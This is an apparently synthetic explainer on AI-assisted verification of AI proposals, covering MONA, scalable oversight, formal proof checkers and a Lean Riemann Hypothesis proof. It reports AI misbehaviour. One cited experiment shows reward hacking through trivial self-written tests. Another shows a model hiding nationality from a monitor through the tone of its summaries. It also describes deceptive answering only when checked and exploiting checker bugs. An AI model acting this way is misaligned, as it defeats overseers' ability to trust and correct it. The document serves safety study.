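# Expanding what humans can check with AI-assisted verification tools

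## The requirement that people can check an AI's strategy

In AI safety, the checkability requirement is the rule that an AI may carry out only strategies that people have been able to check. A strategy is a plan, design or course of action that the AI proposes, together with any code or argument that belongs to it. The rule keeps the final decision with people, but along with bad strategies it blocks some good ones that are too long or too strange for anyone to follow. AI-assisted verification is an attempt to let more of these good strategies through without dropping the rule. People use software, much of it built by or from AI, to check proposals that they could not check unaided.

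In a hypothetical case, an AI proposes new control software for a regional power grid. It plans to install the software a few substations at a time and forecasts fewer blackouts. The grid's engineers must decide whether the AI may go ahead. If they cannot work out whether the software is safe, they must refuse under the requirement, even if the forecast is right.

The case for such a strict rule starts with how AI systems learn. In reinforcement learning, developers score what a system does, and training pushes the system towards whatever scores highest. If the score misses part of what the developers wanted, the system can end up with harmful behaviour that scores well, which researchers call reward hacking. Developers can correct this when they notice it. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, addresses the cases where nobody notices because nobody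 understands the strategy. It cites AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, as evidence that training does not confine a system to strategies human experts can follow. AlphaGo's Move 37 in the second game looked like a blunder to top players, who saw only after the game that it was brilliant. Go has exact scoring, so a baffling move that wins is a good move. A power grid has no such exact measure of success, so a baffling strategy that scores well may be a discovery or may exploit a mistake in the scoring, and people cannot in general tell which.

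Farquhar and colleagues built a small example of the bad kind. For each programming problem, a language model wrote test cases and then code to pass them. A second model graded the tests for correctness but ignored whether they covered the problem. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the first model learned to write tests that were correct but trivially easy, followed by code that passed them and did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. The researchers left this opening on purpose, so the result doesn't show how often this happens in practice, but it does show that one part of a strategy can pass inspection and still corrupt the check on the next part. The grid engineers face a similar problem because the AI that wrote the software also wrote the main argument for trusting it.

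### Commands, previews and independent judgement

The idea that a powerful AI should ask before acting is older than these experiments. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished a "genie", which carries out a command and then waits for the next, from a "sovereign", which has an open-ended mandate to pursue long-range objectives on its own judgement. With a genie, a human can decide what to do next after each command. *Task-directed AGI*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, describes it as an advantage that a genie can question its user before and during a task, provided it recognises that something is ambiguous.

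Bostrom also considered a genie that would show the user a preview of a command's main results and ask for confirmation before acting. He did not think this gave genies much advantage over sovereigns, because a builder could add the same preview to a sovereign. He had even less faith in stopping the system afterwards, because it will disregard an order to stop if carrying out the command has become one of its final goals. This is a good reason to have people decide before the system acts.

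A preview is still much weaker than a check. *Superintelligence 15*, a post for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, explains that the future is large and a conversation is short, so the system has to summarise. A person will notice a subtle flaw only if the summary draws attention to it, which requires the system to already have some sign that the person would mind. If the system is wrong about what people want and has no sign that it is wrong, the preview will look fine.

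In the grid case, the preview is the AI's forecast. Engineers who approve the software because the forecast is favourable are relying on the AI's opinion of its own work. To meet the checkability requirement, they must be able to judge the software, the plan and the grounds for the forecast themselves.

### Producing a strategy and recognising one

The checkability requirement is that an engineer can tell whether a proposed strategy is good before anyone carries it out. She doesn't have to be able to think of the strategy herself, but it isn't enough for her to see that it was good only after it has reduced blackouts.

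Requiring that people could have produced the strategy themselves would be even safer, but it would remove most of the reason for having a capable AI. Farquhar and colleagues face the same choice when they compare ways for an overseer to approve an AI's individual steps. In the most restrictive arrangement, the overseer approves a step only if it would help her finish the job herself, which they think is probably too conservative. In the least restrictive, she waits for the real outcome and scores that, which is ordinary reinforcement learning and allows reward hacking. They prefer an arrangement between the two, in which she predicts how useful the step will be if the AI carries on, without seeing what it does next. This preference relies on the claim that evaluating a plan is easier than generating one, which not everyone accepts.

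Theoretical computer science has a more precise version of the gap between producing and recognising. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) note that a judge with limited computing time who examines answers directly can settle only questions in a class called NP, roughly those where a "yes" comes with evidence the judge can verify quickly, however long it took to find. A completed sudoku is the usual example of such evidence, which a forecast about next winter's blackouts lacks.

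People recognized that Move 37 was a good move only after it was played. Someone who finds out too late that a Go move was bad will lose at most a game, but engineers may find out that a grid strategy was bad during a blackout. The staged plan helps a little, because engineers can watch the software run at a few substations before they approve the rest. However, that trial will not reveal a fault that appears only when the whole region runs on the new software.

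### Three responses to the cost

Any rule that requires people to recognise a strategy as good in advance will exclude strategies like Move 37. One response is to keep the rule and accept the loss of those strategies. Farquhar and colleagues take this approach with their proposed training method, MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval). In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system learns to take a step now because of the reward it brings later. MONA rewards each step separately. The reward includes an overseer's estimate of how much the step improves future prospects, and the step's later results never affect it. Training therefore favours a long plan only where the overseer can see how each step helps.

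The researchers concede that a move like Move 37 would be difficult or impossible to reach by this method. In early 2025 they did not recommend the method for the systems of the day, which they thought had limited capacity for harm. In their programming experiment, however, the model trained with MONA did better on the held-back tests than the ordinary model, even though it earned less of its training reward, so some of the reward it gave up did not reflect better code.

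Still, the drawbacks of requiring that people can check an AI's strategy can become too great. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger (2020) judges each proposal partly on whether the resulting system could do the jobs people want advanced AI for. He notes that doing nothing is quite safe, but finds it as unacceptable as an unsafe proposal because it leaves the world where it would have been anyway. *Superintelligence 15* adds more mundane drawbacks: someone must be available to consent, people are slow, and well-overseen systems may lose out to more autonomous ones, especially if the oversight mostly guards against unlikely disasters.

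Such pressure pushes people to lift the rule and trust the AI instead. AI companies have partly done this in their own engineering. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, cite reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes 75% or more of their new code, and quote an OpenAI researcher who says he barely looks at raw code any more. Anthropic reported that by August 2026 its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's research and development work. Under the definition of "leads", a human supervises and approves the output but, as Bodkin and colleagues point out, does not have to understand it. They regard such approval as meaningless.

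A good record on strategies that people can check is weak evidence that an AI can be trusted with strategies they can't check, which are the only ones affected by lifting the requirement. Bostrom considered checking a random sample of an AI's answers and, if all of them were correct, inferring that most of the others probably were too. But he also recognized that an AI that aims to deceive can answer correctly whenever it expects that people could verify the answer, and mislead them elsewhere.

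The remaining response is to keep the rule and enlarge the checkable set, meaning the strategies that people can accept or reject within a stated time budget and error rate. *Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026) argues that the boundary of human authority should stay where it is as AI grows more capable, while exercising that authority takes less effort. For software, the paper proposes that people stop judging every change to the code and instead judge the decisions and contracts that the code must respect, which are short, stable and far fewer. Machinery would handle the step from those to the code. The paper marks both the principle and the proposal as opinion. On the grid, the engineers might approve a rule that no line may carry more than its rated load, and leave a tool to establish that the software obeys it.

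This kind of work is part of a larger field called scalable oversight. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun et al., 2022) defines scalable oversight as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task requires. A solution has to keep supervision reliable after the AI has passed human level.

Researchers have proposed many oversight protocols, but few have been deployed. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists giving the weaker overseer extra computing power and having capable systems debate each other as common approaches, but warns that they might not scale to superhuman systems. Bodkin and colleagues (October 2026) found no documented case of a leading AI company using such protocols in production.

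### A simple model of the cost

A little notation helps in comparing the three responses. Let S be all the strategies open to the AI. Let H0 be the unaided checkable set, the strategies in S that people can check without tools, and H1 the tool-assisted checkable set. For any set, let V be the value of its best member. The competitiveness cost of the rule, when people have no tools, is

V(S) − V(H0)

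and the share of that cost which tools recover is

(V(H1) − V(H0)) / (V(S) − V(H0)).

People can always decline to use a tool, so H1 contains everything in H0, and the share lies between 0 and 1. (If V(S) equals V(H0), the rule costs nothing and there is nothing to recover.)

Suppose, using invented numbers for the grid, that the best strategy of all avoids 10 million customer-hours of blackout per year, the best that engineers can check unaided avoids 4 million, and the best they can check with tools avoids 5.5 million. The competitiveness cost is 10 − 4 = 6 million. Tools recover 1.5 million of that, or 25%, and 4.5 million remains lost. Keeping the rule yields 4 million without tools and 5.5 million with them. Lifting it yields 10 million if the AI finds the best strategy and picks it. If the AI picks something else, the result could be anything, including a large increase in blackouts.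 V(S) is therefore the most that trusting the AI could yield, and the competitiveness cost may well overstate what a cautious operator gives up.

The number of strategies in H1 does not matter by itself. A tool that lets engineers check ten thousand more designs, each worth less than 4, recovers nothing. The comparison holds only for a fixed budget and error rate, since a longer review or a laxer standard would enlarge both H0 and H1.

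The error rate is the easier of the two to get wrong, because engineers might measure it on ordinary proposals and then apply it to proposals that an AI has, in effect, selected for winning approval. Farquhar and colleagues show formally that even a system trained with MONA has an incentive to manipulate whoever approves its steps. In another of their experiments, a model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. A monitoring model read everything it wrote and penalised any mention of nationality. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the monitor found almost nothing to penalise, yet the decisions still depended on nationality, which the model conveyed through the favourable or doubtful tone of its summaries. The penalty does not seem to have caused this, because the model still hid the information when the researchers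 accidentally reversed the penalty and rewarded mentions of nationality.

The share is also hard to measure. It has the same form as performance gap recovered, which *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) introduced for experiments in which a weak model supplies the training labels for a strong one. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes the numerator as the strong model's score after that training minus the weak model's score, and the denominator as the strong model's score with correct labels minus the weak model's score. On standard language benchmarks, the largest strong models often recovered more than half of the gap. On the harder task of learning which ChatGPT answers people prefer, they usually recovered about a tenth. Researchers could compute these fractions because they had the correct labels. Nobody has V(S), because finding it would require putting a value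 on strategies that no one can check.

Researchers usually get around this by using tasks where somebody does know the answer. Bowman and colleagues used a design called sandwiching, in which the AI is better at the task than a typical person but worse than an expert. Non-experts try to get reliable answers with the AI's help, and experts mark the results only at the end. In a first, simplified trial, existing answer keys stood in for the experts, and participants chatted with an unreliable assistant while they answered exam questions or questions about a story they had no time to read in full. With the assistant, they scored about 10 percentage points higher than the assistant alone and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided. The trial was small, with 100 questions per task. The researchers also excluded one of the five participants in each group, because that person did far better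 unaided than the rest (84% against 57% on the exam questions) and so did not need the help being tested. Within those limits, the trial is evidence that even plain conversation with a fallible AI can make people's judgements more accurate. For control software that no living engineer can understand, there would be no answer key to check those judgements against.

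## What changes when a person checks through a tool

An engineer who reads control software line by line forms her own opinion of it. If she runs a verification tool on it instead, she gets a result, such as "proved", and has to work out what that means for the software. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026) divides such a check into a claim, which somebody states in ordinary words; an artefact, which the tool runs on, such as a formal theorem, a statistical script or a simulation model; and a verdict, which the tool reports. A sound tool guarantees only that the verdict is correct for the artefact. If it reports that a theorem holds, the theorem follows from the axioms, but the theorem may not mean the same as the claim.

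One claim tested was that the largest value of x·e^(−x), for x ≥ 0, is 0.37. The true maximum is 1/e, or about 0.3679, so the claim is false if 0.37 is exact and true if it is rounded. An AI wrote a formal version of each reading, and Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, accepted a disproof of the exact version and a proof of the rounded one. Both verdicts are correct, and only the person making the claim can say which reading they meant.

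The checkability requirement adds a fourth step, in which a person relies on the verdict and lets the AI act. The grid engineers claim that the new software obeys the rule that no line may carry more than its rated load. That may already be the wrong claim, because voltage can collapse and black out a region while every line is within its rating. An AI then writes the artefact, which is a mathematical model of the software and the network, plus a theorem that the load on each line stays within a listed limit. If the AI took the limits from a winter table, when cold air lets lines carry more current, the theorem allows overloads in summer. The verdict, "proved", could be wrong because of a bug in the proof checker. Even if the claim, artefact and verdict are all right, the engineers can still rely on the verdict in the wrong way. They might install a newer version of the software than the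 one in the proof, or skip the trial at a few substations because they mistake a proof about line loads for a proof that nothing will go wrong.

### What the person inspects instead

With a tool, the engineers have to inspect the specification (the precise statement of what the software must achieve), check that it matches what they want, and inspect the tool. They no longer have to follow the strategy itself.

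This can be far less work, mainly because a specification can be much shorter than the thing it specifies. In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026), Leonardo de Moura, the chief architect of Lean, describes an AI that rewrote zlib, a widely used compression library, and proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original. The theorem is a few lines long, and a reader who accepts it can skip both the compression code and the proof. De Moura also suggests using a slow program that is obviously correct as the specification for a fast one. The grid engineers might write a program that tries every switching option, and have the AI prove that its own much faster program always picks an equally good one.

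The engineers can also reuse the tool. Suppose, with invented numbers, that reading one software update takes them 200 hours. Vetting the tool takes 400 hours and agreeing on a specification takes 100, but after that, confirming that the artefact matches the software and the network takes only 10 hours per update. The first update takes 510 hours with the tool and 200 without it. Ten updates take a total of 600 hours with the tool and 2,000 without it.

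*The Specification Spectrum* objects that anyone who wants a full proof must first write a flawless and complete specification. This is easy for compression, where the decompressed data must equal the original. A goal such as "keep the region supplied through the winter" is much harder to specify. Checking through a tool therefore saves the most work when the goal is simple and the means are complicated, and may save none when the goal is as complicated as the strategy.

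Some companies have shifted people's work to writing specifications, even though they have no proofs that the code meets them. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) describes StrongDM, a security software company whose AI team neither writes nor reviews code. Its people design specifications, curate test scenarios and watch the scores, while AI agents do the rest. A test score is weaker evidence than a proof because it covers only the scenarios somebody thought to include. It matters a good deal that people choose those scenarios, because in the programming experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, the model that wrote its own tests learned to write trivial ones.

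A person can sometimes check the fit without reading the whole artefact. Eigner and colleagues propose changing one constant or assumption and running the check again. If the engineers cut the limit on a busy line to almost zero and the tool still reports "proved", the proof never used that limit.

### The trusted base

A check's trusted base is everything that must be right for the check to mean what it seems to mean. For the grid software, this includes the proof checker, the compiler that turns the source code into machine code, the substation computers, the table of line ratings and the people who wrote the specification.

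In April 2026, the blogger kirancodes set an AI agent to attack the verified zlib, as described in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*. The agent used fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of malformed inputs to try to make it crash. After 105 million runs, it had found no memory errors in the verified application code, but it had found two bugs elsewhere. One was in the part that reads archive files, for which nobody had written a specification. The other was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program uses. The runtime is part of the trusted base, which the proofs assume to be correct.

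A trusted base can also grow when someone picks a convenient option. Lean allows a proof to rely on the result of running compiled code, which adds the compiler to what a reader has to trust. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a text-handling function whose compiled code and logical definition gave different answers. The company's researchers used that contradiction to get Lean to accept a "proof" of the theorem. Lean's core checker was not at fault. The list of assumptions that Lean prints on request included the reliance on compiled code, but a person who looked only at the verdict would have missed it.

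### How many bad strategies get through

Even a good check lets some bad strategies through, and how many depends on what people feed into it. Let b be the share of proposals that are bad, m the fraction of bad proposals that the check accepts, and g the fraction of good proposals that it accepts. Among the accepted proposals, the share that are bad is

b·m / (b·m + (1 − b)·g).

Suppose 10% of proposals are bad, and the check accepts 95% of good ones and 5% of bad ones. Out of 1,000 proposals, 900 are good and the check accepts 855 of them. It also accepts 5 of the 100 bad ones. So 5 of the 860 accepted proposals are bad, or about 0.6%, compared with 10% without the check.

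Now suppose developers have optimised the AI to pass the check, so that half of its bad proposals get through. The check accepts 50 bad proposals along with the same 855 good ones, so about 5.5% of accepted proposals are bad. The engineers would see almost no difference, because the number of accepted proposals has risen only from 860 to 905. If they tested the tool again on ordinary faulty software, it would still catch 95% of the faults.

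An AI can get a bad proposal past a checking tool without being cunning, simply by revising and resubmitting it. If each new version has an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 14 versions passes is 1 − 0.95^14, or about 51%. The same software is therefore a much weaker safeguard when an AI can run it without limit than when people run it once.

### Checks that make the same mistakes

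One remedy is to add a second check and approve only what passes both. If each check misses 20% of serious faults and the misses are independent, both miss a given fault 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. If they miss exactly the same faults, the figure stays at 20% and the second check adds nothing. In between, it is

p² + ρ·p·(1 − p),

where p is each check's miss rate and ρ is the correlation between their misses.

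Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this kind of correlation for AI judges, which are language models that grade the output of other models. The judges chose the better of two answers where the right choice was known. Ten judges built from five smaller models had an average error correlation of 0.206. By a standard formula, 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.206), they supplied about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as they would have with independent errors. If that correlation held for the two checks on the grid software, both would miss about 13% of serious faults rather than 4%. Comparing chatbot answers differs from inspecting control software, so the 13% is only an illustration.

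It is not clear how to find judges with different blind spots. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models from the same developer share more of their errors, which would be a reason to mix developers. But Hossain and colleagues found about as much correlation between leading models from different companies as between three of Google's. Changing the type of judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) finds that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one model built specifically for making decisions. Mixing strong and weak judges did give Hossain and colleagues much more independent evidence. However, the weak judges were often wrong, and on the main benchmark a vote among the three strong models was still more accurate than a vote among the mixed group.

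Agreement between tools is even less useful for checking the step from claim to artefact. Three tools that all receive winter line ratings will all report that the grid is safe. Eigner and colleagues count agreement as evidence only that the tools processed the artefacts correctly, and only if the tools work on different principles, such as formal proof and numerical calculation. They admit that their own system has a weakness because, although several different tools check each claim, one AI writes the input for all of them.

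### Checks whose odds the AI cannot change

The 5% error rate was a problem because the AI could raise it. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) look for checks whose error rate the AI cannot raise. They borrow from interactive proofs, a part of theoretical computer science in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover it does not trust. Their goal, which they call verifiability without transparency, is for a person to be able to decide whether to accept a claim by checking its details, without seeing inside the AI or knowing how it reached its answer.

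In the main example, an AI proposes a conference schedule and claims it has no conflicts. Before questioning the AI, the organiser lists every requirement, for instance that a speaker's two sessions don't overlap. She then picks a requirement at random, asks the AI for the relevant entries and compares them with the original records. If the list has J requirements and the schedule breaks at least one, each draw has at least a 1/J chance of picking a broken one, however persuasive the AI is.

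For passed checks like this to justify accepting a claim, several conditions must hold:

- The claim and the records stay fixed during the review, so a revised answer starts a new one.
- There is a known limit, q, on the chance that a false claim passes a correctly executed check, whatever the AI does.
- The person executes each check correctly with at least a known probability, c.
- The person decides beforehand how much evidence is enough.
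- The number of rounds has a limit, and a claim that runs out of rounds fails.

Questions that only help the person understand the answer don't count as evidence. Under these conditions, a false claim passes a single check with probability at most 1 − c(1 − q), and the upper bound for several checks is the product of their individual bounds. The person accepts the claim only when this product is no higher than her chosen error level.

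Freivalds' check works well for matrix multiplication. It multiplies both sides of a claimed result by a random list of zeros and ones and compares the answers. A wrong result passes with probability at most one half. If the person does each check correctly 99% of the time, a wrong result passes five independent checks with probability at most 0.505^5, or about 3.3%, even if every check done incorrectly passes.

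Repeating checks works badly for the schedule. With 100 requirements and a person who is right 90% of the time, each passed check multiplies the limit by only 0.991. Reaching a 5% error level takes more than 300 passed checks, and Zhang and colleagues allow the organiser 20. Checking every requirement once would take 100 checks, and she would still miss a lone conflict 10% of the time. Every Freivalds check has a good chance of revealing an error anywhere in a matrix, but the organiser can find a conflict in a schedule only if she happens to look at it. Grid software is more like the schedule, because if it fails in one operating state out of a million, a check of a random state will almost always pass.

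More checks also give a true claim more chances to fail. If the AI answers adequately 99% of the time and the person checks correctly 99% of the time, a true claim has at least about a 67% chance of surviving 20 checks.

The condition about the person is the hardest to establish. The probability c has to hold even when an AI supplies accurate records in a form that is confusing to check, so an average success rate from a user study would not be enough. Zhang and colleagues have not tested their method on people. They show that small checks can meet error targets that one large check misses, but that comparison uses assumed numbers for mental effort. When they halve the assumed effort of the large check, it meets the targets too. The guarantee also covers only one review of one claim, so an AI that is allowed to revise and resubmit 14 times can weaken it as described above.

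They did run simulations in which a second language model played the human. It asked questions freely instead of following the conditions, so the results show how well questioning works without them. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 defended deliberately wrong answers to difficult science questions, the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 6% of them, or 9% when Sonnet was told that its questioner was a smaller model (a difference that could be due to chance). Haiku did much worse on a harder exam where Sonnet was answering honestly. It accepted 32% of Sonnet's wrong first answers unchanged and only 25% of the right ones, so its acceptance was no reason to believe an answer on those questions.

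### When to trust a tool that an AI built

The engineers may want an AI to build the verification tool as well, since it could do so faster. The safest way to use such a tool is to keep it out of the trusted base by having something simpler check its output. For example, an AI-built program might search for a way to reroute power after a line fails. The search is difficult, but a short program can check the result by adding up the load on each line. As Eigner and colleagues point out, a mistake in the program that finds an answer can make the check fail, but it cannot make a false statement pass. Formal proofs work the same way. AI Prospects' *Breaking Software Bottlenecks* argues that nobody needs to trust the AI that writes a proof, because proof checkers are small and simple.

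This arrangement needs output that a simple program can check, and not every tool provides it. Many verification systems send their logical problems to a large program called a solver, and people who accept its answer without checkable evidence are relying on the whole solver being correct. In *A Soundness Bug in cvc5's Finite Field Split Solver*, the company TBTL reports a fault in cvc5, a leading solver, that could have invalidated proofs about cryptographic programs.

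If the tool must be in the trusted base, people can check the tool itself. Eigner and colleagues would admit only tools with documented behaviour, a record of validation, fixed versions, complete output including warnings, and a known basis for their verdicts. The Lean Kernel Arena tests competing proof checkers on invalid proofs they must reject and valid ones they must accept. A formal proof about the tool can go further than tests. In *Lean4Lean*, Carneiro (2026) proved parts of Lean's core checker correct, and the work exposed a bug that could have let a false theorem through. Testing is weakest against an AI that leaves a gap in the tool on purpose, because a test suite covers only the faults its writers thought of. A proof about the tool also needs a checker, so the chain of checkers has to end in something small enough for people to read.

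People can also have independently built tools check the same artefact. Comparator is a program for validating Lean proofs, and its documentation on Reservoir lists the correctness of Lean's core checker among the program's assumptions. Adding a second checker, nanoda, weakens this to the assumption that at least one of the two is correct. The second tool has to be actually independent of the first. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* warns that lean4lean derives directly from Lean's original checker and probably shares some of its bugs.

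Even truly independent checkers protect less against an AI than against accidents. According to *The Lean Language Reference* (2026), published by Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean, a bug found in July 2026 let false theorems past the core checker. Nanoda did not have that bug but had a different one, and a researcher showed that a single proof could exploit both. An honest mistake would be very unlikely to trigger two unrelated bugs at once, but an AI optimised to pass both checkers might find a proof that does. De Moura wants verification to come from someone other than the AI's vendor, to avoid a conflict of interest. For the grid engineers, this would rule out a checker from the company whose AI wrote the control software, but a checker written by another company's AI might still contain some of the same mistakes.

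## Formal proofs and the programs that check them

Lean is a proof assistant, meaning it has both a language for writing formal proofs and a program for checking them. The kernel, or core checker, accepts or rejects a proof, and the rest of Lean helps people and AIs write one.

Suppose the grid engineers want to show that a line stays within its rating as long as the software caps its load at or below that rating. In Lean, the theorem and its proof take three lines:

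```
theorem within_rating (load cap rating : Nat)
    (h₁ : load ≤ cap) (h₂ : cap ≤ rating) : load ≤ rating :=
  Nat.le_trans h₁ h₂
```

The first two lines are the statement. The first names the theorem and introduces three whole numbers, and the second gives two assumptions, h₁ and h₂, and then the conclusion. The last line is the proof term, which the kernel checks. It uses `Nat.le_trans`, a theorem in Lean's library that turns a proof of a ≤ b and a proof of b ≤ c into a proof of a ≤ c.

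Lean treats every statement as a type, much like "number" or "text" in ordinary programming, and a proof of the statement as a value of that type. To check the theorem, the kernel works out the type of the proof term. Here h₁ has the type load ≤ cap and h₂ has the type cap ≤ rating, so the whole term has the type load ≤ rating. This matches the theorem's conclusion, so the kernel accepts the proof. If h₁ and h₂ were swapped, the right side of the first inequality would no longer match the left side of the second, and Lean would reject the proof. Lean doesn't check what "load" and "rating" refer to. The same theorem is true of three prices, so the engineers have to make sure that it describes their power lines.

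`Nat.le_trans` has its own proof term, which may use further theorems. Every such chain ends in definitions, the kernel's built-in rules, and axioms, which are statements Lean accepts without proof. Most mathematics in Lean needs at most three axioms. One makes two statements equal if each implies the other. Another lets mathematicians treat equivalent objects as equal after grouping them together. The third lets them pick an element from any collection that isn't empty. An author can leave a gap in a proof by writing `sorry`, but Lean records the gap as an extra axiom, which appears whenever someone lists the theorem's axioms.

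Few people write long proof terms by hand. As Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber* explains, a large program called the elaborator turns shortcuts and automated steps into full proof terms, and the small kernel only checks the result. Xataka compares the kernel to an auditor, who can tell whether a company's accounts add up without knowing the business. A mistake in the elaborator should do little harm, because the kernel will reject a bad term wherever it came from.

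The kernel applies the same few rules at every step, so checking a long proof takes more time and memory but no more insight. Long proofs are harder for human referees. In 1998, Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. After four years of review, a panel of twelve referees would say only that they were 99% certain of it. Hales then worked from 2003 to 2014 to have a machine check the proof.

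Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* addresses the worry that using one computer to check another is circular. It answers that the two programs are very different, because AI models are statistical while the kernel follows fixed logical rules. An AI can affect the kernel's verdict only by choosing which proof to submit. This is harmless if the kernel is correct, but it lets the AI exploit any fault in the kernel.

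### The Riemann Hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, which he had found with the company's AI model Claude. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that all zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line in the complex plane, apart from some well-understood exceptions. If the hypothesis is true, it gives the best possible limit on how much the number of primes up to a given size can differ from the expected number.

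Alpöge released a short note and a Lean archive rather than a conventional paper with a full proof. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) reports that the archive has 175,187 files, with about 17 million lines, 819,000 theorems and lemmas, and no comments. At ten seconds a line, one person would need about 47,000 hours to read it, or more than 20 years of full-time work. Alpöge says he has not yet mastered large parts of the argument himself.

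Eight days before the release, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published four questions to ask about any proof that somebody claims to have verified in Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement from 21 November, uses them as its criteria. (Mathlib is Lean's shared library of mathematics.)

The statement has to be the right one, because a flawless proof of the wrong theorem would pass every other check. Alpöge did not write it. He used a definition that was already in Mathlib, which says that for every complex number s:

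if ζ(s) = 0, s is not −2, −4, −6, …, and s ≠ 1, then the real part of s is 1/2.

The negative even numbers are the well-understood exceptions. The zeta function has no value at s = 1, but a function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so the definition leaves that point out. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the project that put this theory into Mathlib, including a formal statement of the hypothesis. The paper came out more than a year before the proof, so Loeffler and Stoll could not have adapted the statement to suit it. The project also proved Dirichlet's theorem on primes in arithmetic progressions, a classical result that would have been hard to prove with faulty definitions.

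The archive also has to compile, meaning that Lean can process every file without an error. By 21 November, dozens of people had reported compiling it and obtaining the same exported proof. The most detailed record is *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, by the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland (2026). In his run, all 175,187 files compiled. The 8,322 compiled Mathlib files matched the official copies byte for byte, so nobody had tampered with the library that defines the zeta function. The archive's five main theorems, the Riemann Hypothesis and four related results, depended only on the three standard axioms.

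Compiling an archive runs code that its author supplied, and malicious code could interfere with the computer doing the checking. The archive was therefore rebuilt on an isolated machine with no network connection. According to ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*, the rebuild exactly reproduced all 61.5 billion bytes of the exported proof.

Next, the theorem in the archive has to match the statement. A theorem called `riemannHypothesis` could be about something else, because a library can redefine a familiar name. Community members wrote a separate file containing the statement and importing only Mathlib. Two tools, comparator and a comparison mode in the new proof checker con-leche, then compared the statement in this file with the theorem in the archive. Both found an exact match.

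Finally, the proof itself has to be valid. The communities ran checkers on the export, which is a file of data with no code in it that could attack them. Sutherland's record gives these results as of 22:05 UTC on the day of the release:

| Checker | What it checked | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean's own kernel | Every compiled file, one by one | Accepted all | Finished about 18:17 UTC |
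| nanoda, an independent kernel in Rust | The full export | Accepted | 27 min 42 s on 80 processor threads |
| con-leche | The full export, with 1,468,418 declarations | Accepted | 3 min 15 s on 64 threads |
| lean4lean | Every compiled file, one by one | Accepted all | Finished about 21:55 UTC |
| Lean's own kernel | The full export | No verdict yet | Still running on one thread |

Five files exceeded lean4lean's default step limit and passed when Sutherland raised it. Older copies of con-leche and a related checker, con-ron, declined the export because they did not support one kind of definition in it. Neither problem was a rejection of the proof. By the next day, the communities could list con-ron among the checkers that had accepted it.

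Their statement also says that Lean's official kernel had checked the export. Sutherland's record supports the slightly weaker claim that the kernel had accepted each file separately. On 22 November, Maier still listed the kernel's run on the full export as unfinished, along with the last stage of the comparator run, which Buzzard had said he was waiting for. The communities may have relied on somebody else's run. The file-by-file check covers the same proof, so the delay is only a weak reason for doubt.

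Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, so one company's AI helped both to find the proof and to run the checkers. This falls short of the separation between vendor and verifier that de Moura wants. However, the checkers are ordinary programs, and Sutherland published the files and commands needed to repeat the runs, although con-leche needs about 50 GB of memory. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, repeated the checks and found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

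As of early December 2026, no one has reported a checker rejecting the proof. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic released two shorter versions that prove the same results. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) gives the length of the more readable version as about 300,000 lines and that of the more compact one as 76,000, less than half a percent of the original. Rubinstein finished checking the compact version a day later, again without finding an error. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, called the formal proof "exceedingly likely to be correct" but added that no human understands it yet.

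Official recognition will take longer. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a solution, but its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the institute has not decided whether to award the prize to Alpöge. The institute's president, Martin Bridson, said the rules date from before AI.

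### A false proof that two checkers accepted

Four months earlier, Lean's kernel had accepted a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. Starting from 6, for example, gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Nobody has proved or disproved the conjecture.

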